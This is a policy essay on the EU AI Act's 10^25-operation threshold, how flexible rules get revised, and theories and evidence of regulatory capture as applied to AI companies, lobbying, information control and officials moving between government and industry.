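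The scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about an individual model that is below the figure but seems as capable as those above it. The Commission can then place that model in the stricter class, which it can also do on its own initiative. Alerts are a sensible backstop, but the panel has to learn about the model first, and a company below the figure has little reason to come forward. The backstop also came late, because the extra duties began in August 2025, ten months before the panel existed, and the panel's members first met in person on 23 November 2026.

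Early on, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, and other experts also supported a revision, along with a better way for companies to rebut the presumption. By April 2026, tens of models were on course to exceed the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to updating it, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July amendments adjusted the rules on delegated acts but did not change Article 51.

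People who agree that the figure is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. That is a more likely difficulty than the procedure, which can hardly be the cause because the Commission did not need anyone's vote to begin.

### What a two-year review would miss

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the computation needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^25 operations to reach today will take 10^25 ÷ 6^t operations after *t* years. The table also gives results for a threefold rate, in case the estimate is too high.

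| Years since the start | Operations needed at a sixfold rate | Operations needed at a threefold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^23 |

The AI Office allows at most two years between its reviews of the code. If the Commission reviewed the threshold every two years, a company limited to 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, could match the original level of ability after about 15 months. It could then release such models for the remaining nine months before the review without triggering the presumption. By the time of the review, a developer would need only one thirty-sixth of the original computation to reach that level.

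If the delegated act took another six months to pass after the review, a figure that was exactly right on the day of the review would be about two and a half times too high when it took effect. Slower progress would make all these gaps smaller, but even at the threefold rate, an equally capable model would need only a ninth of the computation after two years.

This suggests that the threshold should fall. But France and Germany wanted it to rise, and the text of the Act gives them some support. The Act singles out models that match *the most advanced*, and these improve each year as companies spend more on training and use better algorithms. A model that only equals the best of 2023 is now far behind, so on this reading it should drop out of the class.

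The other reading is that the threshold is a proxy for danger. If a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, that pathogen is just as deadly when better models exist. The threshold should then fall as fast as efficiency improves, except where vaccines, software patches or other defences have reduced the danger. A single threshold can't both rise with the frontier and fall to track a fixed danger, so legislators have to decide which it should do.

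Computing power alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It also ignores abilities that a model gains after training, such as when a company gives it tools or lets it reason for longer before answering. Since the amount of computing power is available before training, a regulator could still use it to decide which companies must give notice and submit to tests, then use the results to decide which ones have the extra duties. Article 51 already leaves room for this, because it allows the Commission to assess abilities with benchmarks and other technical tools.

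The tests would need constant revision too. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that test questions leak into the data used to train later models, so a model may score highly only because it has seen the answers. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the result. And a test may measure the wrong thing. Meta checked whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but not whether its safeguards could be removed, which anybody who downloaded the model could do cheaply. Paskov and colleagues wanted a standing group of independent researchers, attached to the scientific panel or to the Act's advisory forum, to keep the testing standards up to date. That would take much more work than changing one number, but the tests would measure something closer to the actual danger.

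### Two bodies that revised their rules

The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is a good precedent for loosening rules as knowledge improves. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set up the committee that autumn. The NIH's 1976 guidelines prohibited some experiments and required containment for others, using four grades of laboratory and specially weakened bacteria.

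Much of this was guesswork, and researchers began to test it. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments with that strain were exempt. In the 1980s the committee also took on gene transfer in human patients.

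The NIH could move quickly because the guidelines were a condition of its grants rather than a statute. To change them, its director published a proposal, took comments and the committee's advice, and decided. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, and a law from that year could easily have fixed the strictest precautions in place. The arrangement's weaknesses were that companies without NIH money followed the guidelines only voluntarily and that the NIH was regulating research it paid for.

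The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for tightening rules. Article 6 requires member countries to reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that they convene at least a year beforehand. The panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel, which includes engineers from industry, studies whether substitutes for a chemical exist and what they cost.

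The countries can then speed up the cuts to a chemical already on the treaty's list by making what the treaty calls an adjustment. They try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. An adjustment normally binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical to the list takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

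The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. The members used the procedure in 1990 to agree to phase them out entirely by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

For AI, the most useful feature of the Montreal Protocol is that changes to how strict its controls are can be made quickly, while changes to what they cover are slow. Its four-year timetable would be much too slow for AI. CFCs are also easier to regulate by quantity than computing power is. A tonne of a given CFC does about as much damage this year as last year, while 10^25 training operations produce a more capable model every year.

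### More chances for lobbyists

One drawback of flexible rules is that companies can keep reopening arguments they have lost. A company may have to wait years to reopen an argument over a statute, but a code reviewed every two years gives it another chance at each review. Large companies can send staff to every workshop, which a small charity or a university department usually can't. Revisions of technical rules also get less press attention than new laws. Companies lobbied over the first EU code and will presumably lobby over the second.

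The EU's experience so far doesn't fit this worry very well. In 2026 legislators postponed duties that were in a statute, the hardest kind of rule to change. The threshold stayed where it was, even though the Commission could have raised it as France and Germany wished. These are only two cases, and the late standards explain part of the postponement. Companies also didn't get everything they could have hoped for from the changes to the statute. Raposo (2026), who thinks that the Act regulates too much, called them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. But the cases suggest that making a rule hard to amend gives it limited protection, because companies can lobby a parliament too. If a rule misses companies' models, it can also suit them very well that nobody updates it.

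Fixed review dates prevent lobbyists from choosing when the rules are reviewed. A company can't force a review just before a launch, and other groups know when to prepare. But a fixed date can be much too far away, as the arithmetic on the threshold shows, so a serious incident or an alert from the panel should be able to start a review early.

A regulator that must publish its reasons will find it harder to give way to a company. To justify a higher threshold on grounds of safety, the Commission would have to explain why the models it was exempting from the extra duties were safe, and scientists could check the explanation. A competent lawyer can justify almost any decision, so this works only if the regulator also publishes its evidence and someone outside the industry has the money to study it.

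The legislature can also limit how far the regulator may change the rules. In the 2026 amendments it told the Commission to remove, by 2 August 2027, duties that duplicate other product-safety laws, but only where this does not reduce the overall level of protection. A similar limit might let the Commission lower the threshold by itself but raise it only with the scientific panel's published agreement. A complete ban on loosening the rules would be a mistake, because it would have made the NIH keep expensive precautions against a danger that its own researchers had found to be small.

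An expiry clause is stronger than a review clause, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. This clears away obsolete rules, but it also helps anyone who wants no rule, since they only have to delay the renewal. The AI Act applies a mild version to the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, although either can revoke it at any time. Nine months before the five years end, the Commission must report on how it has used the power.

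Renewal by default makes sense for the power. The threshold, however, stays at 10^25 if nobody acts, and legislators who want it to track a fixed level of danger might prefer one that falls by a set fraction each year unless the Commission publishes reasons to stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration already approves some changes in advance, through what Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls a novel mechanism for AI devices that evolve after they go on sale. The manufacturer submits a plan of future changes and, once the agency authorises it, can make those changes without a new application.

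The set fraction may be wrong. If legislators assumed sixfold progress and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be four times too low after two years, and the extra duties would fall on some models that pose no unusual danger. The companies that made those models would soon complain and bring evidence, so the regulator would learn of the mistake. It is less likely to learn that a threshold is too high, because the companies that benefit have an incentive to keep quiet.

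## How firms capture a regulator, and how capture is proved

A company that profits from an out-of-date rule has good reason to track every revision, while most of the people who bear the risk have never heard of the rule. The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), built a general theory on this imbalance. He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it mainly benefits them. In return, they give political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions.

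### Why five firms can beat 50 million people

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, limits on new competitors, help against rival products, and fixed prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep competitors out, because a cash subsidy would attract newcomers to share it. In one of his examples, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In another, from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

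To explain how industries get their way in a democracy, Stigler drew on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little.

Suppose a rule is worth £500 million to five firms and costs 50 million people £20 each. The public loses £1 billion, twice what the firms gain, so the rule would fail in a well-informed referendum. But each firm would gain £100 million. If a lobbying campaign costs £10 million, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still gain £90 million.

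The public could match that campaign for 20p a head, far less than the £20 each person stands to lose. But the money would be hard to collect, because a successful campaign protects people who didn't contribute as well as those who did, and no single contribution noticeably affects the result. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Most people wouldn't even consider whether to contribute, because finding out what the rule does would take time worth more to them than £20.

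Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so on this theory they should find it easy to organise. The public's stake is also harder to notice than a £20 price rise, because it is partly a small chance of a very large harm.

Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. Licences keep competitors out, so he tested whether American states licensed an occupation earlier when it was larger or more concentrated in cities. Across 11 occupations, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant. All nine were in the direction he expected, but he acknowledged that the results were not robust.

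People with small individual stakes also win sometimes. Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 book on preventing capture, gives the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Congress created it in 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the national press covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York State. Such coverage gives voters free information that they would not have paid for.

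Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, corrected the theory in 1976 to allow for such cases. His regulator wants political support and can get it from consumers as well as firms. It favours the firms until raising their profits further would lose it more support among consumers than it gained from the industry. In the example, it might settle for a milder rule that is worth £300 million to the firms and costs each person £12. The firms still do well but get less than they asked for, and a scandal or a well-organised consumer group can move the regulator further towards consumers.

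Peltzman later added that a rule can benefit both the public and the largest firms. One of his examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. Compulsory testing of AI models could have the same effect. If the biggest developers gained from it, that would be a reason to look for cheaper tests for small firms, but it would not show that the tests were useless.

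### The price of an honest report

Stigler and Peltzman said little about the relationship between a legislature and the agency that works for it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) models that relationship with three parties: a legislature, a firm, and an agency that supervises the firm for the legislature.

The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but the legislature doesn't, so a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and collect more money than it needs. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can hide this proof but cannot forge it, so a corrupt agency can lie only by reporting that it found nothing.

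The model applies easily to AI if the secret is how dangerous an AI system is instead of a firm's costs. A corrupt tester would only have to find a flaw and report a clean result. The lie would be hard to detect because honest testers often miss flaws too.

The firm will pay for that lie if it can afford to. But an official gets less out of a favour than the firm spends on it, because bribes carry legal risks and most people would rather have cash than an expensive dinner. Laffont and Tirole assumed that the firm must spend £(1 + λ) to give the agency something worth £1. The share of its gain that it can pass on is therefore 1/(1 + λ), and the agency reports honestly only if

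reward for honesty ≥ firm's gain from a lenient report × 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose that a lenient report is worth £200 million to a company, perhaps because it can launch a model before its rivals, and that λ is 4. The company must spend £5 for every £1 that reaches the agency, so the most it can offer is a fifth of £200 million, or £40 million. To prevent capture, honesty has to be worth at least that much to the agency. If it were worth only £30 million, the company could deliver favours worth £35 million at a cost of £175 million and still gain £25 million.

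Some of the reward can be a promotion, a larger budget or a good professional reputation, but £40 million is far more than any government would pay its testers for telling the truth. The practical remedies therefore change the other side of the inequality.

| Remedy | Firm's gain from a lenient report | Share it can pass on | Smallest reward that keeps the agency honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £200 million | 20% | £40 million |
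| Smaller stake | £50 million | 20% | £10 million |
| Harder side-payments | £200 million | 5% | £10 million |
| Second supervisor | £200 million | 20%, but the firm must pay two agencies | £20 million, for whichever agency reports first |

Laffont and Tirole emphasised reducing the stake. In their model, the legislature pays a firm that seems to have high costs on terms closer to simple reimbursement. A firm then gains less by pretending to have high costs, but a firm that really has them also has less reason to cut them. An AI regulator could reduce the stake by approving a release in four stages, so that only about £50 million of the company's gain depended on each report, but a safe model would then reach most of its users later. If a decision didn't depend on the agency's report at all, nobody would have a reason to corrupt the report, but there would be little point in having the agency.

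Side-payments are hard to block because they take many forms. Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon and the hope of a future job with the firm was more common. They also listed friendships, contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and a firm's willingness to refrain from criticizing the agency in public. Banning one of these leaves the others available. Banning officials from industry jobs also makes it harder for the agency to recruit experts, who are already scarce.

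A more selective rule might do better. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) showed that a firm may prefer job offers to secret bribes, because everyone can see a job offer and learn that the firm rewards leniency. They found that a blanket ban on officials taking such jobs was usually less efficient than a rule based on what the official had reported. For instance, an official who had exposed a serious fault might be free to join a company immediately, while one who had reported nothing would have to wait.

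A second supervisory agency makes it more expensive for a company to buy silence, provided that either agency can find the proof alone. If the legislature offers £20 million to whichever agency reports the fault first, the company has to give each agency at least £20 million in favours to keep it quiet. Providing £40 million in favours would cost the company £200 million, which is its whole gain. The legislature therefore needs to offer only half the reward it would need with one agency.

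Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later studied this remedy. Moss and Carpenter quote their conclusion that dividing information between regulators limits what each can hide and makes collusion harder. But Moss and Carpenter warn that the remedy could backfire in very complex industries, where the regulator's main problem may be that it doesn't understand the evidence. Splitting a small group of specialists between two agencies could leave both more dependent on the firms.

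The condition is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how much capture will occur. Nobody knows the true share for any AI company, and the 20% is only an illustration. Laffont and Tirole also assumed that the legislature wants what is best for society, which they called an oversimplification. If the firm has already won over the legislature, there may be nobody left to offer the reward.

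### Capture without bribes

Officials who would never sell a report can still come to depend on a company for information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a company can gain control of a rule by sending the regulator more information than anyone else can process. American agencies have to consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the senders don't have to be brief. Letters, meetings, technical comments and petitions pile up. Groups with less money can't afford to read it all and drop out, which leaves the agency with hardly anyone to point out what is wrong or irrelevant in the company's material.

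Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, measured the imbalance in access to the US Environmental Protection Agency as it wrote standards for toxic air pollution. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups had 0.7. Industry therefore had far more access at the stage when a draft is easiest to change. The contact counts alone don't prove that industry got its way, or that it was wrong when it did, because the agency also needed to learn how the factories worked.

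The same thing could easily happen in AI. A developer could answer a request about one failed safeguard with 50,000 pages of logs, and a team with three weeks to test the model would have to choose between reading them and running its own tests. One remedy is to limit the length of submissions and require a summary that the developer's engineers must vouch for. Wagner also suggested that courts should defer less to a regulator's rule when only one side had participated vigorously in making it.

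Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, he argued that before the crash of 2008 the financial sector persuaded regulators that deregulation was good for the public. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, summarises three mechanisms he identified: regulators are more likely to accept an opinion from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. All three may well apply when an AI tester who used to work at a frontier company talks to a former colleague.

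None of the remedies in the table does much about this, because the official is acting honestly and would turn down a bribe. Advice from outside the industry should help more. Kwak recommended academic advisory boards, recruits from more varied backgrounds, and a "devil's advocate" inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view.

Cultural capture is also difficult to identify. Kwak (2013) wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part was telling it apart from ideology. Regulators who favour light rules for AI because their friends in the industry do could make the same decisions as regulators who have studied the evidence and think strict rules would do more harm than good.

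### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a standard of proof that applies to every kind of capture. Somebody who alleges it should do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for other people to challenge and possibly refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry.
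3. Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Suppose that, after a year of meetings with developers, an AI regulator drops a requirement to test models that companies use only internally. To prove capture, a critic would first have to argue that the harm the tests would have prevented outweighed their costs, then show that dropping them made the public worse off and the developers better off, and that pressure from the developers helped to cause the decision. A list of meetings isn't enough, because the regulator may have learned at them that the tests didn't work. Better evidence would be an internal memo in which the regulator's staff called the tests effective, followed by a final decision that copied a company's wording and didn't answer the memo.

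Some famous evidence of capture looks weak by this standard. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older, and said the industry should make use of it. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one person with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

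Many economists have taken Stigler's recommended shortcut of inferring a rule's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that any regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. For instance, W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust in factories once they met those limits. He presumed that they liked the limits because newcomers would have to pay to comply. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have survived for other reasons, such as inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American law.

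### Is the charge made too easily?

In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom (2013) called capture a "much-abused" idea and asked for more rigour. Several case studies that Moss and Carpenter discuss support this complaint. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. When Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record, they found no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and the makers of radio sets, had supported the decision.

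The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, is a less clear case of capture, although it became a standard example after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry had put pressure on the agency, but that voters and elected politicians had also wanted drilling, and that legislators had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Blaming the companies alone could lead to the wrong reform, such as a ban on gifts to inspectors when the law itself gives the agency conflicting goals.

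A regulator can rely on an industry's expertise without being captured. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that in a very complex field, even a regulator that wants only to serve the public may have to make rules that suit the industry, because it needs information that only the industry has. The public may still be better off than with a ban or no rules. If an AI testing body changes a test on the advice of a company's engineers, judging whether it was captured means asking if it checked the advice and would have accepted the same argument from a critic.

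But a strict standard will also miss real cases. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge this but think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the case that comes closest to meeting their standard, and even there they describe proof of the industry's action and intent as elusive. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, concludes that perhaps no case meets the standard without controversy.

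Most of the difficulty in proving capture comes from having to show intent. Carpenter and Moss apply this test to cultural capture too, so a critic has to show that firms set out to change how regulators think. Wagner, however, argued that a flood of information can distort a rule even when nobody means it to. That is not capture as defined here, but the public ends up with the same bad rule.

Accusations of capture should meet a strict standard of proof, because a false accusation can ruin an honest official's career or discredit a useful agency. But a legislature shouldn't have to prove capture before taking precautions, such as requiring a regulator to log its meetings with companies and publish the reasons for its decisions, just as a bank audits its accounts without suspecting its staff of theft. These records would also make capture easier to prove or rule out later.

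### Weak and strong capture

A rule may be worth keeping even when there is solid proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss distinguish between weak capture, which makes a rule less useful than it should be, and strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule. Stigler's followers, by contrast, often treated deregulation as the natural cure for capture.

Moss and Carpenter express the difference with four quantities. *B* is the benefit of a rule, *K* is its cost, *C* is the loss that capture causes, and *η* is the smallest net benefit that would make the rule worth having. A rule that was worth having before capture is strongly captured if

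*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

Suppose a testing rule for AI prevents £900 million of harm a year and costs £400 million, and that any net benefit is worth having, so *η* is zero. If companies weaken the rule and this costs the public £200 million a year, the rule still has a net benefit of £300 million. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If capture costs £600 million, the public loses £100 million a year overall and the capture is strong.

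The size of the industry's influence doesn't determine whether capture is strong or weak. A rule with benefits of £450 million and costs of £400 million would become harmful after a loss of only £60 million. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they found little credible evidence of it in the American agencies that their book covers. In AI this is much harder to calculate, because a rule's benefits (*B*) depend on the chance of disasters that have never happened, so people who agree on everything a company did to influence a regulator could still disagree about whether the rule is worth keeping.

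The remedy for strong capture also depends on what the firms wanted. Stigler worried about firms that use regulation to keep competitors out, and abolishing the rule would take that advantage away. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem now is corrosive capture, in which firms get a regulator to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. If AI companies had done this to a regulator, abolishing it would free them from its rules entirely, so it would be better to replace it with one that could enforce them.

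## How AI companies influence the bodies that oversee them

Specialists in AI policy worry more about companies weakening the rules than about companies using them to keep out competitors, according to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans, including congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time.

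| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems, measurements and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and dinners, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom officials listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
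| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or offer favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of regulators or standards bodies | 1 |

Only one interviewee discussed information overload, which Wagner considers a serious problem in American environmental regulation. This is likely because few officials were writing binding rules for general-purpose AI in early 2024, so companies had little rulemaking to overwhelm with information.

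The counts reflect what experts noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed policy. Wei and colleagues found some of their interviewees through people they knew, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. No American, British or European rules for such models were in force yet, so the interviewees could say little about enforcement.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, so they would have struggled to agree on what the public interest was, which is the first step in proving capture. Only three interviews touched on the use of regulation to limit competition. One expert thought developers had no reason to try this because they had not yet turned their models into successful products, but they have since done so.

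Wei and colleagues found that the number of people lobbying on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of the 2023 lobbyists. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with the industry. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Election spending came later and was larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours stronger rules.

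Spending on this scale is good evidence that companies are trying to influence regulation, but not that they succeed. Most of the money goes to influencing legislatures, so it affects an expert body later, through the powers and budget that legislators give it. Companies can also influence the body directly, through the information it has, the people it employs and the sources of its funding.

### Information

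A company that controls access to a model also controls much of what officials learn about it. It can withhold awkward facts or present only its best examples. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies claimed to know nothing about working conditions at their data suppliers. One interviewee compared arguing with developers over technical detail to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Officials may lose such an argument even when they have a good point about policy, because the other side produced all the numbers.

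Companies can also shape the debate by acting first. Several developers published their own safety frameworks before any law required one, which gave legislators a model to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills up to June 2026 with foreign rules and the companies' voluntary frameworks. It found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice had become law.

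We would expect that result if companies were steering the legislators, but also if cautious legislators preferred requirements that somebody had already tried. To prove capture, a critic would need evidence beyond this pattern that the stricter bills were better for the public and that the companies' efforts helped to defeat them.

Research on antidepressants has measured how much selective information can mislead. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) traced 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three appeared as failures. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that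 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

The FDA was better informed than the doctors because companies had to register their trials and submit the results, and because the agency had staff who could reanalyse the data from scratch. An AI testing body needs similar reporting rules and staff.

Governments have invested very unequally in such staff. In 2024 the first American institute had $10 million and around a dozen people, while the British one already had dozens of researchers, according to Araujo and colleagues. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that government must do the testing itself at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. Some companies at least partly agree. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed building government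 testing capacity that might eventually replace private evaluators.

An oversight body that tests models in-house still needs computing power to run them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the main American suppliers of cloud computing are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products that a regulator would oversee. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities, which partly solves this problem.

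Nobody has published evidence that a company used its control of information to change a finding by an AI testing body. This is only mildly reassuring, because a body that softened a report to keep its access would be unlikely to disclose it.

### Jobs

An oversight body needs staff to test AI systems, and they often come from the industry or leave for it. This movement, called the revolving door, can affect the body's decisions. Recruits from the industry may bring its assumptions with them, and officials who hope to work there may avoid offending a future employer.

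Prominent people have already moved between government and AI companies. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US centre in 2024. The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he had left office. Wei and colleagues also heard about Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some duties.

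Companies sometimes pay for posts inside government as well. One interviewee thought that giving congressional offices more technical staff made them less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be due to industry influence or to legislators understanding the proposals better, and nobody can tell the two apart without knowing which proposals were good.

#### Matt Clifford and ARIA

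In the most disputed British case of 2026, Matt Clifford tried to hold a public post and a job at an AI company at the same time. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI. In September he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

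The government had known about Clifford's plans for a month. Officials learned of them on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to profit from what he learned at ARIA.

Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister. She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone leave the room. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying that he did not want his new job to distract from its work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

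McDonald let Clifford stay as ARIA's chair until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the government looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department manages conflicts of interest, but he gave no example of a conflict that would be too serious for recusal. Onwurah said questions remained, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

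The case is far from proof of capture. ARIA funds research and does not regulate anyone, and no one has identified a decision it took in Anthropic's favour. The letters document a conflict of interest that officials examined and thought they could manage. Their judgement looks too optimistic, because recusal can keep a chair out of a vote but cannot stop the chair from knowing which research the agency is about to fund, or the staff from knowing where the chair works. Recusal also works best when conflicts are rare, and they would have come up constantly at an agency that funds so much AI research.

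#### Do future jobs make officials lenient?

Two American studies reach different conclusions about whether officials favor firms that might later hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms that might hire them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the extra patents were of lower quality.

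In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They judged how tough the lawyers were by measures such as the damages recovered and whether the chief executive was named as a defendant. Overall, the results suggested that the prospect of a job in a private law firm made lawyers more aggressive, though there were signs of leniency in some smaller groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

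The difference probably comes from what the future employer is looking for. A law firm that defends companies against the Commission wants someone who is good at such cases, and officials can show that they are by winning them in open court. A company that applies for patents gains directly from a lenient examiner, and the examiner risks little by being lenient, because each grant is one of thousands of decisions that hardly anyone reviews.

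The prospect of a job in industry could affect AI testing in two ways. It should encourage testers to be thorough when they try to break a model's safeguards, because a developer's security team would pay for that skill. But it could encourage leniency when staff decide whether a worrying result is serious enough to delay a launch. Like patent examiners, they make that decision in private and rely on judgement, and the company gains at once from a generous answer. If the comparison holds, a testing body should worry less about its best attackers leaving for industry than about the people who write its conclusions hoping to work there.

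Former officials can also sell their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They had the same expertise as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator.

The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period after leaving office, during which a former official may not take certain jobs or lobby certain people. A ban on lobbying former colleagues deals with the sale of connections and barely limits a technical expert's career. A ban on working for any AI company would also reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would deter recruits and remove the incentive that seems to have made the securities lawyers work harder. De Chiara and Schwarz's proposal to let an official's record determine the restriction follows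 the same reasoning.

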